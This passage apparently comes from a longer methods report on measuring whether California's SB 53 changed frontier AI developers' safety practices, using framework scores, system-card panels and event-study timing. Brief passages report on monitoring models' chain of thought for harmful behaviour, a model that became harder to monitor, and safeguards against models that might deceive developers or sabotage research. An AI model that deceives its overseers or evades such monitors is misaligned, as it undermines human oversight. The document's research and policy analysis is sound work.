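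Because Stelling and colleagues keep their criteria fixed and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, another team could score the 2026 versions in the same way. The existing scores are low, which leaves plenty of room for improvement to show. The alternative baseline is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It records only which of nine elements each framework contains. By December 2025 all twelve frameworks contained three of them: safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a policy on updates. The counts for those three could not rise after SB 53, whatever the law's effect. Only eight frameworks gave conditions under which the developer would halt development, which left room for that count to increase.

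A follow-up would need to allow for imprecision in the scores. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one from 25% to 50% would raise the overall score by less than 0.4 points, so a change of two or three points might come from a handful of judgement calls. The reviewers who checked the scores had seen the original scores, so their agreement does not show how much an independent team's scores would differ.

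The criteria measure commitments, not whether developers keep them or whether the promised process would work. A developer could score well for setting a precise threshold even if that threshold is far too high.

### When commitments move to another document

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 because the policy was more comprehensive. That was sensible for an assessment at one point in time, but a comparison over time needs both documents.

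Suppose a voluntary framework contains ten commitments. After the law takes effect, the developer moves six of them word for word into a new compliance framework, deletes one and leaves three where they were. A researcher who reads only the voluntary document will find that seven commitments were removed and conclude that the law weakened the developer's commitments. Reading both documents shows that only one was dropped and six gained legal force, so the law probably strengthened the commitments on balance.

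Changes to Anthropic's commitment on security audits are hard to classify. Zhu quotes version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic expected its audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its security controls, and testing by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0, which rewrote much of the policy, dropped this passage. The compliance framework contains a shorter one, in which Anthropic commits to testing its security controls regularly and having them independently reviewed. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed, then changed the code to moved. A single code cannot show both that the commitment lost detail and that it may have gained legal force.

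Zhu counts moved commitments towards the share of weakenings. This makes little difference so far, because there were only eight and the share is still 75% without them. It could matter more as other developers divide their promises between documents. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

The better approach is to treat all of a developer's standing safety documents as one body of commitments, and to record what each commitment promises and which document contains it. A researcher can then report changes in content separately from changes in legal status. This requires old versions of both documents, which are not always available. Anthropic's compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. The passage on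 security reviews comes from the fourth, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework already contained it in December 2025 or whether Anthropic added it after removing the longer passage from its voluntary policy.

According to the surviving changelog, Anthropic changed at least one threshold in its voluntary policy before changing it in the legal compliance framework. It revised the threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026 and updated the compliance framework to match on 24 July.

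### Privacy policies and trackers under the GDPR

Researchers have made far larger comparisons of company documents from before and after a law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required companies to tell people how their personal data was used. It also restricted that use directly, so it was not purely a disclosure law.

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. About 73% of the sites that already had a privacy policy updated it close to the GDPR deadline, and by then roughly 85% of all the sites had one. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 English-language policies. The later versions were considerably longer,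 covered more of what companies did with data, and were more specific on average, although some covered more practices only by becoming vaguer. Sites outside the EU also rewrote their policies, probably because of spillover from the law.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured the GDPR's effect on behaviour rather than on documents, which had changed a great deal. The study recorded which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used when somebody visited them. For visitors from the EU, that use fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the overall fall had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising firms, which regulators had watched most closely.

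So websites' policies and their use of outside firms both changed at first, but only the policy changes lasted. A researcher who compared only the policies from early 2018 with those from 2019 would have found a thorough and lasting overhaul, and could easily have assumed that the change in websites' use of outside firms had lasted too. The three studies used different samples, so they do not show that the same sites rewrote their policies and then returned to their earlier use of outside firms. Showing that would require matching each site's policy text to its trackers.

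The persistence among advertising firms suggests that scrutiny affects whether a change in practice lasts. That isn't encouraging for SB 53, which provides for no routine inspections. The GDPR studies could also use data that anyone can collect by loading a web page and recording what it connects to, and AI researchers mostly lack data that is so easy to collect.

A few of the promises in safety frameworks are similarly easy to check. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025. Outsiders could notice this without expert coding. They can find far less evidence of whether developers kept their promises about internal thresholds, audits and trials.

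## Comparing system cards item by item

System cards report tests that developers have run, so they reflect practice more directly than safety frameworks do, although the evidence still comes from the developer. Cards also appear more often, because a company that revises its framework once a year may release several models in that time.

### One row per release

A researcher can turn the cards into a panel, a table with one row for each model release and one column for each feature to compare. Five columns cover most of what a card shows about safety methods. The example entries come from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which OpenAI published on 5 February 2026 with a new programming model.

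| Column | Entry for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Four sets of biology questions, three cyber benchmarks, two tests of AI research skills |
| Elicitation (how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities) | 3 to 16 attempts at each cyber task; refusals to answer biology questions counted as successes |
| Outside testers | Irregular and Apollo Research (private evaluators); the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies |
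| Safeguards tested | 3,526 hours of attacks on the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests |
| Time before release | December and January for those attacks; no dates for the other outside tests |

Yes-or-no entries would lose much of this detail. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards by hand, but a column recording only whether a government had tested the model would have the same entry if the institute had spent ten weeks. The red-teamers who spent 3,526 hours on the monitor tested it with two earlier models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, so the panel also needs to record which version each group tested.

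Elicitation matters because a model that fails once may succeed on a later try. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts looks weak if testers give it only one, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. OpenAI used 12 attempts to score one of its hacking benchmarks. A developer that cut the number to one could publish a much more reassuring result for the same model, and SB 53 sets no minimum.

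Two tests with the same name may also differ. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model has to break into simulated networks. The February 2026 version had 15 scenarios. Four were new, and OpenAI had fixed a flaw in another. The system card lists a pass rate of 47% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, or 7 out of 15, but shows no result for that model on the four new scenarios. Its pass rate on the other 11 was 64%. A researcher should compare models only on scenarios that all of them attempted.

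Counting the published results can mislead too. OpenAI used to report hacking challenges at high-school, college and professional level, but now reports only the professional ones because its models became so good at the others. A count would show this as a decline in testing. Cards also contain mistakes. OpenAI's text lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the model that solved a scenario called Leaked Token, while its table lists GPT-5.2-Codex.

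### Required and unrequired items

The best comparison that cards allow is within the card itself. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require them to report how often a model deletes a user's files by mistake or how much electricity its training used, though some cards include such things. If the law matters, reporting of the required items should rise more than reporting of the unrequired ones:

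estimate = (*R*₂₀₂₆ − *R*₂₀₂₅) − (*U*₂₀₂₆ − *U*₂₀₂₅),

where *R* is the number of required items in a developer's card and *U* the number of unrequired ones. This is difference-in-differences with kinds of item in place of groups of developers, so it needs no uncovered developers.

The figures below are invented. They describe one developer and a list of ten required and ten unrequired items, each the result of a particular test. A researcher with only the cards can fill in the first two rows.

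| Invented example | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests that the card reports | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Unrequired tests that the card reports | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Required tests that the developer ran | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Unrequired tests that the developer ran | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The estimate from the cards is 4 − 1 = 3. But the developer was already running eight of the required tests in 2025 and reported only five, so most of the apparent improvement comes from better reporting.

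*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a common format for AI test results, has the same problem with its completeness scores. It warns that developers may present a high score as evidence of good testing when the score only measures documentation. Disclosures about the security of model weights show a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence from most of the companies they scored at the end of 2024. In 2025 another group of researchers asked companies directly and found that 8 of 13 disclosed their measures. The two studies did not cover the same set of companies, but the 2025 researchers attributed the better result partly to new disclosures that their own questions had prompted.

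The invented developer also dropped two of its unrequired tests, perhaps because the staff who ran them were busy with the required ones. Even a researcher with full access to the company's records would calculate a difference of 1 − (−2) = 3, although the developer added only one required test and ran fewer tests overall, 15 instead of 16. The researcher should therefore report the two changes separately as well as the difference between them. Choosing unrequired items that involve different staff also helps. For example, measuring electricity use takes no time from biologists, so the law is unlikely to displace it, but there is also less reason to think it would have followed the same trend as biological testing without the law.

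Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the statute as covering assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework". If a developer removes a test from its framework, the card may no longer have to mention it. A researcher who sorted each year's items by that year's framework would miss the removal. It is safer to use one list for every year, drawn up in advance from the frameworks that predate the law.

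The small number of developers again limits what the design can prove. If the law had no effect and each developer's estimate were equally likely to be positive or negative, the estimates for five developers would all be positive once in 2⁵ = 32 times, a p-value of 0.03. With two developers, the p-value could not fall below 0.25.

The design is also valid only if both kinds of item would have risen equally without the law, which is hard to defend. Developers have reason to do more catastrophic-risk testing in particular as their models become more capable, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to do many of the same assessments. Meta could be a useful check because it was the only one of the five developers most likely to be covered by SB 53 that had not signed any part of the Code by late 2025.

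Outside testers can help show where a developer's reports differ from its practice. A named evaluator can confirm how long it had access and what it found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers host evaluators continuously and let them examine at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. Such evaluators could count the tests that a developer ran but never reported, though they could reconstruct what it did in 2025 only if it had kept good records.

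### Transparency before the law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the longest-running measure of what developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition.

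| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Measured transparency rose and then fell sharply just before SB 53, but the way it was measured also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's web page, reports that companies "score worse this year" and that the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and nine were unchanged. Much of the earlier rise came from the switch to company reports, in which firms disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

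Some of the decline is probably real. Six companies' scores fell from 2024 to 2025, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), so the arrival of low scorers such as xAI cannot explain all of it. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

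Disclosure may not have been rising steadily before the law. If it was falling, a developer whose 2026 card looks just like its 2025 card might have disclosed less without SB 53. The nine unchanged indicators would give a cleaner trend, but nine is very few and they were not chosen to match SB 53.

The scoring is fairly reliable, since two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. But companies could then respond to their draft scores, and these responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. A company that ignored the researchers' emails one year and answered them the next could therefore gain several points without changing its safety methods.

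The 2025 edition is more useful as a baseline than as part of a trend. The researchers gathered most of their evidence before Newsom signed SB 53, on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. For the five developers that the law most likely covers, the table shows two things that the law now requires in some form and two that it does not.

| Developer | Risk-test results at release (required) | Names of outside risk evaluators (partly required) | Any environmental figures (not required) | How researchers can get free access (not required) |
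|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

On this measure, Anthropic and OpenAI had no room to improve on the required items. Any rise in 2026 would have to come from Google, Meta or xAI, or be detected with a finer measure, such as the hours outsiders spent testing. Four of the five developers published no environmental figures, so they could not publish fewer if the law drew effort away. Unrequired items that developers report about half the time would suit this design better.

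The indicator for risk-test results requires a developer to publish its results when it releases the model. A developer that published them a month later would get a "no", so a "no" doesn't mean that the company ran no tests.

A journal has since published the same edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), but no later edition appears to have come out. Applying the 2025 indicators to models released in 2026 would be an obvious next step.

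### What the cards allow a researcher to count so far

Nobody appears to have published a full count of required and unrequired items in several developers' system cards from before and after January 2026. Smaller counts are possible, and they suggest that much change was already under way by then.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists five cards in which it had expanded or revised its hacking tests. It introduced the Cyber Range in April 2025, replaced many of its hacking challenges in July, and added Cyber Range scenarios in August, November and the following February. Three of the five revisions came before Newsom signed SB 53, and four came before the law took effect. Someone who compared OpenAI's cards from early 2025 and early 2026 would find a much larger set of hacking tests and could easily credit the law, although OpenAI was already expanding the tests before the law was signed.

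OpenAI did not change on the two required items in the table above. It reported risk-test results and named outside evaluators for both o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex later. Google DeepMind, which scored zero on both items in 2025, has since published a separate safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model. That looks like an improvement, but the EU Code may have prompted it, since the report's title resembles the name of the Code's safety and security chapter more than anything in California's statute.

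For unrequired items, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a ready-made list. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of dangerous intentions. The list has five indicators:

- whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture
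- how easily a human can read the reasoning
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. Each of the five indicators appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company had reported all five. The list specifies what to disclose but not which test to use, so a researcher would still have to note when a developer switched tests. SB 53 might require a developer to report some of these results if its framework relies on monitoring the chain of thought, so an item may be voluntary for one developer and required for another.

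Developers have continued to report unfavorable results on these indicators. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor in this way than its earlier models, and Google DeepMind reported a milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon. This is some evidence against the fear that SB 53 would lead developers to drop items it doesn't require from their system cards, though the problem had also become more newsworthy.

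The Astra disclosure also provides evidence on whether publicity changes practice. It drew considerable scrutiny, including from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. One release isn't enough to establish that, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI would have done if it had expected to keep the result private.

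### Models that developers use themselves

A developer may have used a model internally for months before its system card appears, and some models never reach the public. Under SB 53, developers send their summaries of the risk from internal use only to the state.

Even the state may not learn much from the summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define when a developer uses a model "extensively", doesn't specify which changes to a system require an update between reports, and doesn't require underlying test data. It also notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, and that these comply with any request. In those cases, a system card that describes how well the released model refuses dangerous requests doesn't show how the version used by staff would respond.

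*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific disclosures because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code spells out what developers should reveal. It covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers would report, for example, how long models work without human steering, what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors, and who has access. The public would get general answers, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

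A researcher could use these questions as extra columns in the panel. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI describes a system that monitors all internal use of its Codex programming agents through its standard tools. The system reviews the agents' actions only afterwards, so it cannot stop harm as it happens. This description partly answers the question about mitigations, but the card omits how long the agents usually work unsupervised, how much of their work a human reviews and how many employees can use them.

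The panel should also record when a practice began. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had started the monitoring five months earlier, around September 2025, and that the system grew out of work before GPT-5's release in August. A panel based only on publication dates would show a new safety practice appearing just after SB 53 took effect.

The count also depends on how "internally deployed" is defined. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* considers a model internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it, which would exclude GPT-5.3-Codex after its release. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run, so their definition would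 include it.

Internal use continues between releases, so it would be better to record it in a second panel with one row per developer per quarter. Occasional outside inspections could supply some entries. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An inspection like this provides direct evidence about practice, but a single inspection provides no baseline.

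### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same card led to the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this classification triggered further duties. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a highly capable model that might deceive its developer or sabotage research, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release. If OpenAI had not done so, it had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

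OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a note in the card explaining that the framework was meant to require the safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

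Critics disputed both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also argued that the company could not show that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a weaker predecessor had already led the rankings for completing long tasks without help.

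The card partly supports the critics on autonomy. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but it also took the hacking results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement doesn't prove that the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous, but OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It assumed high cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but did not assume long-range autonomy, even though its tests for that were weaker.

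The disagreement over wording matters even more because it affects how to interpret OpenAI's statement that its after-the-fact monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required such safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI came close to admitting in the system card that it did not have them. OpenAI's position was that the framework did not require them yet.

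Nolan reports that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding appears to have become public since, so a researcher would have to code the case without a legal ruling on which reading is right.

| Record | Entry | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | No new version; safeguards required at High cyber capability, on the disputed reading | Whether the duty also depended on long-range autonomy |
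| Card | High cyber capability; substitute tests for autonomy; a section on internal use; a note on the framework's wording | Whether the substitute tests were good enough |
| Practice | Internal monitoring since about September 2025, after the fact | Which other safeguards OpenAI had, and whether it would have added any under the stricter reading |

The card would raise OpenAI's score on a disclosure index, because OpenAI discussed internal risks in it and admitted the limits of its monitoring. A study of whether developers keep their commitments might count the same release as a breach. A study of whether the law changed practice might give it no weight, since the monitoring began months before SB 53 took effect and OpenAI did not attribute the monitoring to the law.

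A researcher could run the analysis once under each reading and report both results. The choice will come up again when OpenAI rewrites the sentence in its framework, as it promised in the card. A coder who accepts the Midas Project's reading will then record a weakened commitment, while one who accepts OpenAI's will record no material change.

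## Timing of changes around the laws' dates

OpenAI began monitoring its internal programming agents around the time Newsom signed SB 53, months before the law took effect. Such dates are also evidence, because if a law changed developers' practices, the changes should appear around the time developers learned of the law or came under it.

Economists call the standard version of this design an event study. The researcher treats the law's date as time zero, plots a measure of practice for each month or quarter on either side, and looks for a jump or a change of slope. The usual regression is

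*Y* = developer effect + calendar effect + Σ *β*ₖ × (1 if the developer is *k* periods from its date) + error.

The researcher sets *β* to zero for the period just before the law and plots its values for the other periods. If the law had an effect and no one anticipated it, the values should stay close to zero before the law's date and move away from zero afterwards.

SB 53 took effect on the same day for every developer it then covered, so a regression on those developers alone cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other events in January 2026. The researcher has to either use uncovered developers to estimate the effect of those other events, or project the earlier trend forward and treat any departure from it as the law's effect.

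### Why the effective date is the wrong zero

Suppose an index of safety practice stands at 40 before anyone expects a law, 55 just before the law takes effect, and 58 six months later. Measuring from the effective date gives an effect of 58 − 55 = 3 points, while measuring from before anyone expected the law gives 58 − 40 = 18 points. If the index would have risen by 8 points over the whole period without the law, the effect is 18 − 8 = 10 points.

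Measuring a law's effect from its effective date can give the wrong answer even after subtracting the trend. Suppose developers first expected the law six months before it took effect, and the trend accounted for 4 points of improvement in each half-year. If practice improved by 15 points in the half-year before the law took effect and 3 points in the half-year after, the law added 15 − 4 = 11 points before and 3 − 4 = −1 after. A researcher who measured only from the effective date and subtracted the trend would conclude that the law had made practice slightly worse.

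The figure of 10 is only as good as the figure of 8. If the trend was worth 16 points, the law added 2.

Early responses can also go against a law's aim. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, mention landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could restrict building there. An AI developer might likewise loosen its safety framework before the state can enforce it. If the index fell from 40 to 35 just before the law took effect and then recovered to 40, a comparison across the effective date would show a gain of 5 points, even though the law had not raised the index above its original level.

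### Early response or existing trend

A rise before a law may be an early response to it, or a trend that would have happened anyway and perhaps helped bring the law about. Malani and Reif faced this problem with American states that capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The number of physicians per head rose in those states in the years before a cap and then levelled off. Physicians may have moved in because they expected lower legal risk. Alternatively, the states may have adopted caps for reasons connected with the growing number of physicians, in which case the caps may have had no effect.

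Malani and Reif acknowledge that no test sharply separates the two explanations, so they argue for anticipation from circumstantial evidence. Physicians' lobbies had concentrated on other reforms, and most of the caps applied to every industry. The 1990s wave of caps followed an outcry over a $2.7 million punitive award to a woman who had spilled McDonald's coffee on herself. If a shortage of physicians had prompted the caps, the number of physicians should have been falling beforehand, as it was before caps on total damages, but it was rising. If the states were just friendlier to business, the rise should have continued after the caps, but it did not.

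They also showed that physicians could have known a cap was coming and had a reason to act on it. Two Pennsylvania newspapers ran 84 articles mentioning tort reform in the four years before the state's cap. Moving a medical practice is expensive, so physicians benefit from settling where the rules will be favourable for years.

The preferred estimate without anticipation was that caps raised the number of physicians by 1.1%. Models that allowed for anticipation gave increases of 1.5% to 2.6%. These results are fragile. One version of the analysis gave an effect close to zero, and no estimate was statistically significant when the analysis used fewer than three years of data before and after the caps. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) found no evidence that a different reform, caps on non-economic damages, increased the total number of physicians.

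One of Malani and Reif's models is useful for thinking about SB 53. It assumes that people respond to the law they face today and, less strongly, to the law they expect later:

*Y* today = *β* × (law today + *θ* × law expected next year + *θ*² × law expected the year after + …),

where *θ* is between 0 and 1. Take *β* = 2 and *θ* = 0.6, and assume that everyone foresees a permanent law. It raises practice by 1.8 points two years before it takes effect, by 3 points one year before, and by 5 points once it is in force. Comparing the first year of the law with the year before gives 5 − 3 = 2, less than half the effect. If developers instead expect Congress to override the law after a year, it raises practice by only 2 points while it is in force.

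SB 53 easily meets the conditions about knowledge and motive. Developers followed the bill closely, and a large company needs months to prepare a framework that it can be fined for breaching. The condition about origins is a problem because developers' existing practices shaped the law. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release announcing the main amendments, describes the bill as codifying commitments that leading developers had already made. We would therefore expect those practices to have been spreading beforehand even if nobody had reacted to the bill.

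Later data provide a partial check on whether developers responded early to the laws or followed a steady trend. If controlled trials of biological-weapons uplift spread quickly from July to December 2025 and then stopped spreading, an early response is more plausible. But the spread might also have stopped because every developer that intended to run the trials was already doing so.

### When developers could expect the law

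| Date | California | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes a working group | |
| March 2025 | Working group publishes its draft report | |
| June 2025 | Final report, 17 June | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | Wiener adds publication duties to SB 53, 9 July | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws; EU Code of Practice appears |
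| August 2025 | | EU duties begin, 2 August |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, 29 September | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; President Trump orders a challenge to state AI laws |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect, 1 January | |
| March 2026 | | New York aligns its act with SB 53, 27 March |
| July 2026 | | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, 6 July |
| August 2026 | | EU enforcement powers begin, 2 August |
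| January 2027 | | RAISE Act and the first Illinois duties take effect |
| January 2028 | | Most other Illinois duties take effect, including audits |

After the veto, developers could expect California to try again but could not know what it would require. The working group's final report did not endorse any particular bill. Until 9 July 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so nobody could have prepared for its publication duties by reading it. Once added, those duties looked fairly likely to survive, because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws and New York's legislature had passed a similar bill.

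Early July 2025 is therefore the best single choice of time zero, though it was still far from certain that the bill would become law. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor and did not sign this one for another twelve weeks. Ticong (2025) reported Anthropic's support for the bill on 10 September in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. A sensible study would run the analysis with baselines from before the July amendments, before the signature and before the effective date, and report all three results.

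SB 53's contents also changed before it became law. CSIS found that Wiener's July amendments required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text did not. A developer that hired outside evaluators in August 2025 may have been preparing for a requirement that was later dropped. The researcher should decide in advance whether to count that as an effect of SB 53, because the final law only required developers to describe how they used outside evaluators.

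A serious drawback of using July 2025 as a baseline is that a change in the autumn could be a response to either jurisdiction, because the EU's rules arrived within weeks of the amendments. The White House scores and the AI Safety Index from December 2024 predate both, but using them adds more than six months in which developers' methods could have changed for unrelated reasons.

### What developers published, and when

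Zhu lists the date of every framework version up to July 2026. The next table pairs the most relevant versions with the nearest legal date. It leaves out New York's signing of the RAISE Act, for which CSIS gives only the month, December 2025.

| Document | Date | Nearest legal date | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | EU duties, 18 days earlier | xAI had published drafts in February |
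| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | SB 53 signed, 7 days later | Its usual interval between versions |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 takes effect, 13 days later | EU rules, for parts of the content |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | 30 December 2025 | SB 53 takes effect, 2 days later | EU rules, for parts of the content |
| Anthropic, compliance framework 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | New York's amendment, 25 days later | Anthropic had rewritten its voluntary policy 6 days earlier |
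| Meta, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | New York's amendment, 11 days earlier | Its last version was 14 months old; a new model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | New York's amendment, 21 days earlier | Its usual interval; new cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Illinois law signed, 39 days later | The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex; preparation for EU enforcement |
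| Anthropic, compliance framework 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Illinois law signed, 28 days later | Its revised view of the threats; changes to its voluntary policy in April |
| xAI, revised Frontier AI Framework | 30 June 2026 | Illinois law signed, 6 days later | A half-yearly review; preparation for EU enforcement |
| Anthropic, compliance framework 2 | 24 July 2026 | EU enforcement, 9 days later | A change to its voluntary policy 16 days earlier |

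Only the two documents from late December provide much timing evidence about SB 53, because their wording and dates both point to that law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) opens with the law's effective date and describes publishing a framework as one of the law's key requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes that no other major developer had yet set out such plans. xAI then published its document two days before the law took effect, with a title taken from the statute.

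Anthropic's later versions seem to reflect its own thinking about risk more than the timing of any law. In the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, the company says it introduced new thresholds in version 1.2 because of the threats it has in mind, and another in version 2 because it had revised its voluntary policy. Version 1.1 added risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". CSIS lists manipulation among the risks covered by the EU but not by the American state laws, so that addition probably had nothing to do with California's law.

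Google DeepMind released versions of its framework 263, 230 and 207 days apart. From the first two intervals alone, one would have expected version 3.1 in the spring of 2026, with or without SB 53. OpenAI published a new framework in late May, but SB 53's effective date cannot explain that timing because the duty to publish a framework had applied since 1 January. OpenAI may have wanted a separate legal document after critics accused it of breaching its Preparedness Framework, but the date alone cannot show that.

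There are now so many legal dates that a document could easily fall near one by chance. Seven of these dates, from July 2025 onwards, are the expansion of SB 53, its signature, its effective date, the start of EU duties, the start of EU enforcement, New York's amendment, and the Illinois signature. Of the 396 days from 1 July 2025 to 31 July 2026, 174 are within two weeks of at least one of the seven. A document published on a random day in that period would therefore have a 44% chance of looking like a response to a law.

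Zhu's list contains 18 new versions of voluntary or compliance frameworks from that period. Nine of them fall within two weeks of a legal date, but about eight would do so by chance alone. One of the nine, from the South Korean company Naver, was published the day after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which is surely a coincidence. A researcher should choose the legal date before looking at the publications and say which features of a document would link it to that law rather than another.

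A placebo test, which repeats the analysis on a date when no law took effect, also gives reason for caution. Eight of Zhu's twelve developers published a framework or a new version between 3 and 20 February 2025. The cause was almost certainly that month's AI summit in Paris, the voluntary deadline companies had accepted in Seoul for publishing their frameworks. This cluster is much larger than the one around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, although by then most of these companies already had a framework to revise.

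### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

For years, the best-known success of a disclosure law was Los Angeles County's rule that restaurants display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections in their windows. A local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. The county voted for the rule a month later, and it took effect on 16 January 1998.

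Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, described the introduction of restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles as rapid and unanticipated, which is close to ideal for an event study. Afterwards, inspection scores rose by about 5%, and restaurants with an A took about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Inspectors might just have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 1998 these fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a fuller model that also compared food-related illness with other digestive disorders, they estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

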